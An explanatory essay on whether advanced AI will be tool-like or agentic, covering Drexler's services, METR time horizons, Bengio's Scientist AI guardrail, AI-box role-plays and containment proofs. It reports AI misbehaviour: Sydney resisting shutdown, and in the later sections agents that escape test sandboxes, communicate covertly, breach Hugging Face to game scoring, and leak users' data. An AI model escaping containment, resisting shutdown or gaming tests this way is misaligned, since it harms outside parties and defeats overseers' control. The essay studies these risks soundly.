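Gwern's examples do raise a different problem for step 5, because a program that makes many clever choices inside the computer contains a planner that might pursue aims of its own. Gwern considered this mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an OpenAI language model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. Imitating agents doesn't prove that GPT-3 is one, but it suggests that a program may show some agent-like behaviour even without the instruction to act.

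### Drexler's services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer at FHI best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thought that people on both sides were too preoccupied with single, mind-like machines. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed that general intelligence could come from a large collection of AI services, each of which performs a limited task. He called this comprehensive AI services.

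Drexler began by observing that people develop AI through separate tasks, such as designing algorithms, building tests and designing chips, none of which requires a machine that can do everything. As AI improves, it can take over these tasks one at a time, which speeds up further improvement without any system having to rewrite itself. Eventually, these AI services would include one that develops new services on request, and together they could do whatever people wanted from a general AI. Drexler concluded that a self-transforming general agent would add little value, so people would have little incentive to build one.

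Translation was his example of a service that could be both superhuman and safe. A superb translator might need a deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but each job would still consist of turning one text into another. A system optimised for quality and efficiency would spend its computing power on that, since acquiring resources or protecting itself would only interfere with the work. Developers can also release a system as fixed software after training, so it need not keep learning while it works.

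Drexler's proposal is broader than tool AI. He expected people to want systems that plan and act, and he counted agents with limited tasks, such as self-driving cars, among the services. He thought safety would come mainly from limiting each system's task, resources and time, rather than from leaving every action to people.

He did think people could keep making the important decisions. The need for fast reactions might push them to hand over control in markets and on battlefields, but strategic decisions leave more time and have higher stakes, and people can evaluate the advice they get. He also thought developers could optimise advice without optimising it to win acceptance, which is the difference between the two ways of scoring the sea wall. But he warned that competition might still favour systems whose messages appeal for bad reasons.

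The weakest part of the proposal is the inference that a collection of limited services would be safe. A customer who connects planning, purchasing and messaging services may end up with a system much less limited than any of them. Drexler acknowledged that services could help people build dangerous agents, and that researchers needed to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging.

### Which premises events can settle

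| Premise | Argued by | Kind | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very capable AI can report its plans without acting | Karnofsky | Possibility | Someone building one, though a lack of examples would prove little |
| Advanced AI will mostly run as a tool | Karnofsky | Forecast | What developers build |
| People will let AI act only when very confident that it is safe | Karnofsky | Forecast | What developers do before release |
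| A tool has no reason to deceive its user | Karnofsky | Safety | Tests on tools capable enough to deceive |
| A tool needs much the same safety work as an agent | Yudkowsky | Safety | Attempts to write and test a rule for honest explanations |
| Users will pay to remove people from the process | Gwern | Forecast | Sales, and how much people still supervise |
| Acting makes AI more intelligent | Gwern | Forecast | Comparing tools and agents that had similar resources |
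| Self-transforming general agents add little value | Drexler | Forecast | Whether developers find them worth building |
| Limited services stay limited when people combine them | Drexler | Safety | Tests on combined systems |

Some of the forecasts are compatible. If companies sold millions of agents with limited tasks, Gwern's economic forecast would be right and Karnofsky's wrong, but Drexler's could still be right, since he only doubted the value of agents that transform themselves. Those sales would not show whether a tool of equal ability would have been safer.

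Karnofsky changed his mind about some of this well before companies were selling AI agents built on language models. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) summarises the change, and his longer personal account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, gives the reasons. He had learned more about deep learning and reinforcement learning, and now thought that with reinforcement learning it might be much easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Both methods also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its conclusions. This weakened the claims that tools were possible and likely, as well as his case for safety, which relied partly on users being able to inspect the reasoning.

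Karnofsky gave another reason, which deserves less weight. After Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, he saw no AI researchers use the distinction between tools and agents to argue against the book, and concluded that the distinction was less likely to be important. But he had also found that most of these researchers took little interest in the subject, so their silence is weak evidence of whether the argument was good. He still saw some potential in tools, and his new doubt was mainly about whether anyone could build a useful one. He gave no reason to think that a tool whose reasoning people could inspect would be as dangerous as an agent.

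## How AI agents became ordinary products

Karnofsky forecast in 2012 that advanced AI would mostly run as a tool, and at first he seemed to be right. GPT-3 (2020), ChatGPT (2022) and GPT-4 (2023) could draft a contract or explain a poem, but they produced text only when someone typed a request, and the person who read it decided what to do next. By the end of 2025, AI companies were also selling systems that searched the web, edited files and ran programs for long stretches on their own.

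### The verdict in 2023

Less than a month after GPT-4 came out, Ben_West (2023), in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum who had been right. JP Addison thought both sides had been "fairly wrong". AI had become much more general than the tool camp would have predicted, but it was also "extremely non-agentic", which surprised him because he had expected a system to need agency to become so capable. He was tempted to call it a draw, but when he reread Karnofsky, he found that Karnofsky had mainly argued that AI need not be an agent, which described the AI of 2023 quite well.

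Another commenter, Habryka, objected that language models learn to predict people, who are agents, and that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had tried to talk users out of shutting it down. Addison replied that this was agentic only by a very low standard. Testers at ARC Evals, which later became METR, had needed to coax GPT-4 into taking even simple steps by itself.

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought AI was clearly heading for agents by default and that people would have to coordinate to avoid building them. He also named what would prove him wrong. Five years later, in April 2028, all of the following would have to be true:

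- The most advanced systems are still basically autocomplete.
- They cannot take a long series of actions, with new input after each one, unless a person is involved.
- They cannot learn while in use.
- None of this is because people coordinated to slow the development of agents.

The first two conditions had failed by late 2026, so he can lose only if companies abandon agents within about eighteen months for a reason other than coordination. The condition about learning is closer to holding. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) listed continual learning among the abilities in which AI lagged. Products can now keep notes between sessions, but their models' weights normally stay fixed after release.

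Kokotajlo's test was fairly easy to pass because only one of its conditions had to fail. He had also made the larger claim that AI was on course for "pretty much exactly" the agents MIRI had worried about. An agent that spends an afternoon repairing a program passes the test, but it need not have any goal that lasts longer than that.

### From answers to actions

The first step was scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools. If the model's output contains a request for a web search, for example, the scaffolding runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input. In the spring of 2023, hobbyists ran GPT-4 in this kind of loop with AutoGPT, which had the model break a goal into steps and attempt them one by one.

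AutoGPT and similar programs mostly disappointed people, partly because small errors accumulate. If a system gets each step right with probability 0.95 and cannot repair its mistakes, it completes a 50-step task with probability 0.95^50 ≈ 0.08. At 0.99 per step, that probability rises to about 0.61.

Reinforcement learning on long tasks helped models learn to notice and fix their own mistakes. For example, a developer gives the model a broken program and a set of tests, lets it work over many steps, and rewards it if the tests pass at the end. Training a model to predict text that people have already finished gives it much less practice in correcting itself.

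Companies then turned these models into products. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which controls a web browser using screenshots and mouse clicks. Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code in February. In May OpenAI launched Codex, using a model it had trained with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks. Aguirre noted in March that major companies had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent".

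### What a time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of how far agents have come. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software and research, then had AI agents attempt the same tasks. It fitted a curve relating task length to the chance of success. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of success. For o3 it was about 110 minutes.

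A simplified version of the curve shows what this means. Assume that halving the length of a task doubles the odds of success. If h is the time horizon and t is the time a person needs, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + t/h).

With h = 110, the formula gives a 50 per cent chance of success on a 110-minute task, 80 per cent on a 27.5-minute task, and 20 per cent on a 440-minute task. METR estimates the actual steepness of the curve from the results. An agent may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the agent runs. An agent with a two-hour horizon also fails half the time on tasks of that length, so users can't rely on it to complete two hours of work.

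*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR (2026) later put GPT-4's horizon at about three and a half minutes and the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

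A shortage of long tasks probably explains most of this unreliability. METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. If all 31 took exactly 16 hours and an agent completed about half, its true success rate could easily be anywhere from 32 to 68 per cent, because there are so few tasks. On the simplified curve, its horizon would be between about 8 and 33 hours. The horizon of an agent that completed nearly all of them would be even harder to estimate, because it would lie beyond the longest tasks.

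The human times are also uncertain. If people need less time than METR recorded for some long tasks, an agent that completes them gets too much credit. In a check of its assumptions in March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower the best models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

Horizons also vary greatly with the kind of work. METR (2026) found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. An agent with a two-hour horizon in programming might manage only one to three minutes of clicking through unfamiliar screens. None of these doubts is nearly strong enough to support the idea that the best systems of 2026 only complete text, because a 16-hour horizon cut by 60 per cent is still more than six hours.

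### Demand or better learning

Gwern had given two reasons to expect agents: buyers would want them, and acting would make AI more intelligent. The two are hard to separate now, because the companies that train models to act also sell them as agents, but the order of events helps. The first broadly capable AI systems were language models that had learned by predicting text, which surprised Addison. If a system had to act to become intelligent, those first systems should have been agents. People immediately began turning the language models into agents, although at that point this made the models no more intelligent and often less reliable, so people evidently wanted agents before agents worked.

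A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* reached a similar view. He credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning because there was "a ton of economic value" in agents.

Better learning became more important later. METR attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Training models by having them act probably helped with all of these, though a developer could still use a model trained this way purely as an adviser. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* called reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", but the least bad way to learn how to control something complex. That fits 2025 rather well, since pre-training supplied most of the knowledge and reinforcement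 learning made it possible to use that knowledge over many steps.

A cleaner test would train two systems with the same data and computing power, one to act and one only to report, and compare how well they answer questions. Companies have little reason to pay for the second one. The limited evidence about their motives comes mostly from critics. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, blames the labs' commitment to agents on pressure for immediate profit and lower costs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds national security and developers' wish to see their own work as good. Gwern's prediction of the commercial pressure is stronger evidence, because it came years before there was anything to sell. Companies probably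 built agents because of demand, and the timing depended on when better training made the agents good enough to sell.

Karnofsky's forecast has therefore failed. Many people still use the same models as tools, just as people could use Watson as either a tool or an agent. But the forecast was about what companies would build, and the leading developers did not stop at tools or treat agents as a special case.

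His other two claims, that a highly capable tool is possible and that it would be safer, remain open. Companies would probably have sold agents even if tools were much safer. No pure tool is as capable as the best agents, but that may only be because nobody has paid to develop one.

### Scientist AI

Bengio's Scientist AI proposal is the most detailed recent attempt to show that such a tool is possible. Its first part generates theories that would explain the available data, and its second uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that agency depends on a system's intelligence, the range of actions open to it, and how strongly it pursues goals. They proposed making Scientist AI highly intelligent while limiting its range of actions and its pursuit of goals. It would still need to understand agents, but it could predict what they will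 do without sharing their goals.

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build the system. Its main product so far is a theoretical paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), in which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that the danger comes from how developers train today's models. A model that imitates human writing may pick up human drives, and one rewarded for pleasing people may learn to manipulate them.

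Their first remedy is to label the data. If a mayor says in a speech that a bridge is safe, the training data records that the mayor said so. The claim that the bridge is safe becomes a separate hypothesis, and the predictor has to give it a probability that helps explain the rest of the data, including the speech. A user who asks about the bridge should then get an estimate of how dangerous it is rather than an imitation of what the mayor would say.

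The other remedy, called consequence invariance, is never to reward a prediction during training for what happens after its release. Suppose a model forecasts a run on a bank, the forecast frightens depositors, and the run follows. If developers reward the model for being right, it learns that alarming forecasts bring rewards. In LawZero's design, the training data are fixed in advance. Developers may add the bank run to the data for a later model, but they may not use it to adjust the current one or to choose between versions of it. This builds Karnofsky's separation of calculating from acting into training. It also removes one source of the problem Armstrong described, in which a planner gets better scores for plans that people find hard to resist.

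Separate code, which people can inspect, handles any actions the system needs to take. This code includes a guardrail that asks the predictor how likely some specified harm is if it releases an answer and if it withholds it. The guardrail compares the log-odds, which are the logarithm of p / (1 − p) for a probability p. If the harm has a probability of 0.001 without the answer and 0.002 with it, the log-odds rise by about

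−6.21 − (−6.91) = 0.70.

With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would withhold the answer, but somebody still has to define the harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that withstood heavy optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think theirs can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail, not what the predictor learns. That is an advantage, but a guardrail with a badly defined harm will still let bad answers through.

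The argument for safety rests on a bound. Group all possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective, and let R be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training begins. Let C be the most that training can multiply this share. Then

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out. The bound's usefulness therefore depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small, and nobody can calculate either in practice.

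Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many mistakes that fit together. They imagine the predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users gradually, it might have to approve 100 dangerous messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If the chance of each mistake were one in a hundred and the mistakes were independent, the chance of making them all would be

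0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence. This matters because a network's mistakes on similar questions tend to occur together. If a single blind spot for slow manipulation caused all 10,000 mistakes, the chance could be closer to one in a hundred. Researchers can look for such blind spots by searching for dangerous predictors among those that fit the data about equally well. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

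The bound applies only to hidden goals within the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the bound does not cover deliberate misuse, honest one-off mistakes or larger agents that use the predictor as a component. The paper also lists the requirements for data labelling but gives no finished method for meeting them.

LawZero has not yet shown a working system. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate its core components. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, reports that the organisation plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first is meant to be a guardrail that monitors agents such as Claude and blocks actions it rates as too risky. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio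 thinks the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero began with about $30 million, so it will need a government, a donor or one of the labs to pay for training such a system. Using a predictor to supervise agents would also be a much smaller change of direction than replacing them, which is what Karnofsky had in mind.

### Tools by law, and tools that users convert

Aguirre also wants tools instead of agents, but he defines a tool differently. His Tool AI may act to some extent, so long as it does not combine great autonomy, breadth and intelligence in one system. He doesn't expect the market to produce such tools, so he proposes that governments impose them through legal limits on computing power for training and running AI, strict liability for harm from systems that combine all three properties, and tougher safety requirements for more capable systems. Karnofsky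 had forecast almost the opposite, that tools would be the default.

*AI Safety* (September 2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of a larger system that takes actions. For example, an agent might propose installing a software patch, and Scientist AI would estimate the consequences. Depending on thresholds set in advance, the system would then install the patch, ask a person or choose a safer option.

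One objection to any such adviser is that its users will turn it into an agent. Tallinn told Karnofsky in 2011 that this would take only a few lines of code, and by April 2023 people on the internet were already doing it, as RobertM, another commenter on Ben_West's question, pointed out. Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could use a Scientist AI this way, for instance to build a weapon. They reply that developers can have the system refuse dangerous requests, keep it secure, and rely on the law to deter misuse. These measures seem workable for a model that stays on its developer's computers, but they would do little about a copy that someone had stolen or published.

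Because the objection is about misuse, one can still argue that an agent is safer if it is built from a predictor. If the planning happens in separate code that people can read, and the predictor has no aims of its own, then at least the agent should not secretly work against its user. RobertM would reject this, because he argued that any system able to produce better plans than people must already be aiming at something, whether or not anyone lets it act. The disagreement is over whether a network can become extremely good at predicting which plans would succeed without searching for ways to bring something about. Agents on the market offer almost no evidence on this, because their developers trained them to pursue goals.

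### Agents as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) are among those who think the alarm about agents is misplaced. *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without becoming anything like a separate species. They intend the title as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it. They also call AI a tool, but in a looser sense than Karnofsky's. They mean that people can stay in control of it without a technical breakthrough, which could be true even of a system that takes thousands of actions a day.

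*AI is Not Normal Technology* calls this view "deeply wrong". It accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection seems fair, if limited, because slow adoption gives people time to react to an agent's faults but doesn't make those faults easier to fix.

The success of agent products is compatible with both positions. The agents' behaviour is more informative. In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described several agents that had escaped their containment in the previous few months. Narayanan and Kapoor's view can be right even if agents can do harm, as electricity can, but only if ordinary precautions are enough to control them.

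## Arguments for and against keeping an AI in a box

A common precaution with untrusted software is to run it where it can do no damage. Boxing, which many writers call containment, applies this to AI by limiting the system's contact with the outside world. The limits may be physical, such as a locked room and a computer with no network connection, or informational, such as a rule that the AI can send text to only one person. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, a boxed system might try to get out.

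The argument over boxing conflated three claims. The strongest is that a box could hold a superintelligence indefinitely. A more modest claim is that a box is useful as one of several layers of protection. The third is a forecast that developers would use one. These claims are easier to tell apart when they are about a bank vault. No vault will keep out thieves who have unlimited time, but a vault still makes a bank with guards and an alarm safer, and whether the staff lock it is a separate question.

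### The AI-box role-plays

In the early 2000s people kept suggesting to Yudkowsky that programmers could seal an AI in hardware with a single text channel, and let it out only once they were convinced it was safe. He replied that the person at the other end of the channel was the weak point, because an AI much cleverer than a human would talk its keeper into releasing it. His opponents said they could always just say no.

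In 2002 Yudkowsky offered to test whether an AI could persuade a person to let it out of the box. One person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, and they talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours. Yudkowsky played the AI and agreed to pay Nathan Russell $10 in March and David McFadzean $20 in July if they kept him in. Both men let him out.

After the second game he wrote down the rules. The person playing the AI may not offer real money or make real threats, and a release counts only if it is voluntary, not if the gatekeeper is tricked into typing the words. The gatekeeper must keep talking but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI's player decides the result of any test inside the game. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can provide one and both players treat it as real. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless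 both agree.

People later offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He played three more games on those terms, won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, having won three of his five games overall. Others have since played the game. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a gatekeeper's loss.

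The games show that someone who sincerely cannot imagine being persuaded can still be persuaded by another human in an evening. "I would just say no" is therefore a poor safety plan, and a superintelligence would presumably argue better than Yudkowsky. But the games are weak evidence of how often a gatekeeper would give in. Even if the five games had been a random sample, three wins in five would be compatible with a true rate from about 15 to 95 per cent.

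The players were not a random sample. Yudkowsky at first played only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine how an AI would persuade them. The later challengers seemed to him to be just curious. The one who let him out said afterwards that he had tried to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods, and that he doubted Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win. Later players who got a surprising result probably had more reason to write about it.

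Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret because, he said, people who read one would tell themselves that they would not have fallen for that. He may be right, but the secrecy further weakens the evidence, because outsiders cannot check whether what worked in the game would work on a real guard. He himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

A real gatekeeper would also have far more to lose than $20, and perhaps far more to gain, since the cure for cancer might be genuine. And a laboratory need not give one person sole power over the release, as the game does. Yudkowsky suggested versions with a committee but left others to try them. Suppose that an AI can persuade any given guard with probability 0.6, and that there are five guards whose decisions are independent. If all five have to agree, the chance of a release is

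0.6^5 ≈ 0.08.

If any one of them can open the box alone, it is

1 − 0.4^5 ≈ 0.99.

Adding guards makes a box much safer if all of them must agree to open it, but much less safe if any one of them can open it alone. The safety gain is smaller if an argument that persuades one guard tends to persuade the others.

### The leakproof singularity

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that confinement was impractical. He imagined a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly than he does, so that one hour for them is about 114 years for him. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually offer "helpful advice" that would also set him free.

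The philosopher David Chalmers gave the question its first careful academic treatment in 2010. He proposed creating the first human-level AIs inside simulated worlds whose laws of nature would prevent anything done inside from affecting anything outside. People could then study the systems in many environments before deciding whether to give them access to the real world. He called the ideal version a leakproof singularity, "singularity" being the usual name for runaway growth in machine intelligence.

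Chalmers argued that nobody could build a completely leakproof box. An AI that has no effect on people is useless to them, and observing it lets information out. If it can talk to its observers, it can try to persuade them to release it by describing the diseases it would cure. If it can't talk but has read human texts, it can work out how people think and then act in whatever way will get them to release it. So the designers would also have to stop information from leaking in, including any quirk of the simulation that hints at who built it. He concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to escape would almost certainly succeed.

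This is a strong argument against the first claim, although it assumes that intelligence can always find a way out if one exists, and perhaps that one does exist. Some people may be impossible to persuade, and a simulated world may contain too few clues about its makers. Chalmers cited Yudkowsky's games, the only experiments he had to rely on.

He did support the second claim. He thought an AI only somewhat cleverer than people might stay in its simulated world long enough for them to learn a good deal about it, and that starting this way was almost certainly safer than starting with a robot. If the system seemed benign, people could allow limited communication and later connect it to machinery. Such boxes had wide support. One participant in a later discussion of the role-plays still favoured some boxing because it took little effort and might help, and he reported that almost everyone he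 had asked at MIRI and FHI agreed. Much of the dispute was therefore about the boldest claim, and people who rejected it often accepted the modest one.

Massimo Pigliucci, another philosopher, thought the worry absurd. He wrote on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, that the easiest way to stop a dangerous AI in a virtual world was to unplug the machines running it. This works if somebody notices the danger in time and still wants to pull the plug, but Chalmers worried about an AI that gives its observers good reasons to leave it running. He also pointed out that if the systems were conscious, switching them off would be a form of genocide. He preferred to slow the simulation down while people decided what to do.

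### A proof about every possible program

Another argument against the first claim is mathematical. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that strict containment is impossible in principle because there is a limit on what computers can calculate. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2021.

The limit comes from the halting problem. Some programs finish, and others run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general procedure can take every possible program and input and correctly tell which will happen. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a control strategy that stops a machine from acting when its action would harm humans and allows the action otherwise. This needs a checker, Harm(R, D), which takes a program R and its input D, always finishes, and correctly answers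 whether running R on D would harm anyone. The proof then goes like this:

1. Suppose that such a checker exists and is right about every program and every input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, which by itself cannot hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful part only if T finishes. It therefore harms people if T finishes and harms nobody if T runs forever.
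4. Asking the checker about HaltHarm would then reveal whether T finishes, whatever T and I happen to be.
5. No procedure can do that for every T and I, so the checker cannot exist.

To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could run any program, and that the state of the world, which is its input, could include any input to those programs. They conclude that nobody can compute how to contain it.

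The proof about the checker is sound, but it only rules out a checker that works for every program. Particular programs can still be checked. For example, a program that only prints "hello" and stops will clearly finish. Developers who are boxing one system need an answer only about that system, and they can choose a design that is easier to check. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) is pessimistic about boxing, but it also notes that the result holds only for arbitrary programs.

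Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, the simple programs that write the most symbols before stopping among all programs of the same size. No general method can identify them. When the paper appeared, the best candidate found with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other programs were in doubt because nobody had proved that they run forever. In 2024 a group of volunteers completed a proof that the candidate was the busy beaver for its size, which settled that case even though the general problem remains unsolvable. The example also supports the authors' worry, because the difficulty grows very fast with size. A six-state program known in 2010 runs for more than 10^36,534 steps, and any superintelligence would be vastly more complicated than a six-state program.

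Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment far more strictly than a box requires. Their control must block every harmful action and allow every harmless one. A cautious operator could run a program in isolation for an hour and refuse to use it if it has not finished. This would wrongly reject some harmless programs, but it doesn't require solving the halting problem. A box that lets nothing out needs no checker, and Step 2 itself assumes that T can do no harm while it runs in isolation. The theorem therefore bears on deciding what to let out of the box, rather than on whether an AI can escape from it.

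Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. Engineers can prove that some restricted kinds of software are safe, such as software for train scheduling. But a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty has to take in information about the whole world, and they think such proofs are out of reach on that scale. That is a good reason not to expect a guarantee. They also acknowledge that people use their phones confidently even though nobody can prove that opening an app will not set off a nuclear war. They say computability theory cannot be used to determine whether the same practical confidence would be reasonable for a superintelligence. The theorem is true whether a given box would hold or leak, so it gives no reason to expect one more than the other.

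### What isolation costs

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated boxing as one of four ways to limit what an AI can do. The others were to make it depend on rewards that people control, to run it on poor hardware or give it poor data, and to install tripwires that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous. He recommended these limits only as a supplement to giving the AI good goals. He thought allowing even minimal communication could not fully guarantee safety, but cutting off all communication gives up the benefits of having built the machine.

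An oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, is an attempt to keep some of those benefits. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. One reason, which Stuart Russell gave in 2019, is that an oracle would have an incentive to escape to get more computing power and control which questions people ask it. He still advised developers to build an oracle without internet access if they knew superintelligence was only ten years away.

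The cost of isolation is easy to see in the size of the channel. Ten yes-or-no answers can convey only

2^10 = 1,024

different messages, which leaves little room for arguing with a guard. A reply of 1,000 characters, using just the 26 letters and a space, could be any of

27^1,000 ≈ 10^1,431.

Narrowing a boxed AI's output channel makes the AI less able to manipulate people, but also less able to help them. An engineer could use a channel limited to yes-or-no answers to check whether her bridge design will stand. To get a design she had not thought of, she would need a wider channel, which could also carry a sales pitch or a hidden program.

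Even a one-bit answer can do harm if an oracle lies when asked, "Is it safe to let you out?" Bostrom suggested building several oracles with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only when all of them agree. This would catch a lie told by only one oracle, but it would do much less against a fault they share. It also suits questions with a single right answer better than requests for a design, because two honest oracles asked to design a bridge would rarely propose the same one.

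The trade-off also makes the third claim doubtful. Chalmers expected that financial, intellectual and military competition might push developers to ignore constraints that slow them down. One reader of his 2010 article objected more bluntly that people want machines to help them reach their goals, which a machine confined to a virtual world can't do. That reader expected people to test AIs in isolation but not to keep them there. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who traced the problem back to work in 1973 on confining ordinary programs, thought that an AI should never be released, even if people had reason to believe it was benign. In *The Singularity*, a reply to his commentators, Chalmers answered that somebody will probably build an unconfined system whatever cautious developers do, so it had better be benign.

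These arguments concern different stages of an AI's development and use. Isolation has few drawbacks during testing, when nobody depends on the system's work yet, but many once customers want it to read their email and book their flights. Developers who weigh these drawbacks would isolate their systems in the laboratory and lift the restrictions to sell them, leaving the systems least confined when they deal with the most people.

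## Internet access by default and the return of containment

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and within months companies were giving language models access to the live web. People who argued about boxing an AI had usually imagined a sealed machine with one guarded text channel. Instead, millions of people were typing to some of the most capable models in existence, and hobbyists were connecting those models to tools that let them act. The question of how to box an AI seemed out of date, and few people kept arguing about it.

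### How the subject lapsed

Someone could drop the subject of boxing AI either because they thought boxes would fail or because they expected developers not to use them. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz made a broad version of the second argument. He expected developers to take people out of the loop as soon as those people stopped contributing to it, and he thought competition would push companies to give up features that keep AI a mere tool. This argument about incentives would apply even to an unbreakable box.

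One of Chalmers's readers expected in 2010 that people would test AIs in isolation but not keep them there, which is roughly what happened with AI products. The part about testing got little attention, but developers still tried out unreleased models in sandboxes, software environments that are supposed to cut a program off from everything outside. An unreleased model may need isolation more than a released one because, as OpenAI points out in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, it may not have finished its safety training.

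OpenAI's own rules also focused on release. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would not deploy a model with "High" capabilities in a dangerous field until it had reduced the risks enough. The framework required safeguards during development only if the model reached the next level, "Critical". The risk processes in OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* applied to models it had released, but only in some cases to models it used internally.

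Some people kept working on containment. In *Boxing AIs*, Segerie and Feuillade-Montixi proposed a checklist of precautions for developers to take during training and before release. But people had mostly stopped arguing about whether a sandbox could hold a capable AI that was trying to get out.

### Escapes during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can break into software through a given weakness. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some based on its model GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unreleased model. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents. But about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They got into several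 of its servers. IT Brew's *OpenAI's cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or datasets.

The figures for the agents come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They looked for a way to pass anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but still joined in.

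Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one. The overall counts are probably about right, but their account of the agents' motives deserves more caution.

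Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* mentions Anthropic's disclosure in July that Claude had escaped from testing and breached three companies.

After July, OpenAI acknowledged dozens more cases in which agents under test took unauthorised actions, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). In one case, which involved the public health insurer Medicare, agents disrupted an Australian government website. In others, they obtained information from the websites of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, or leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

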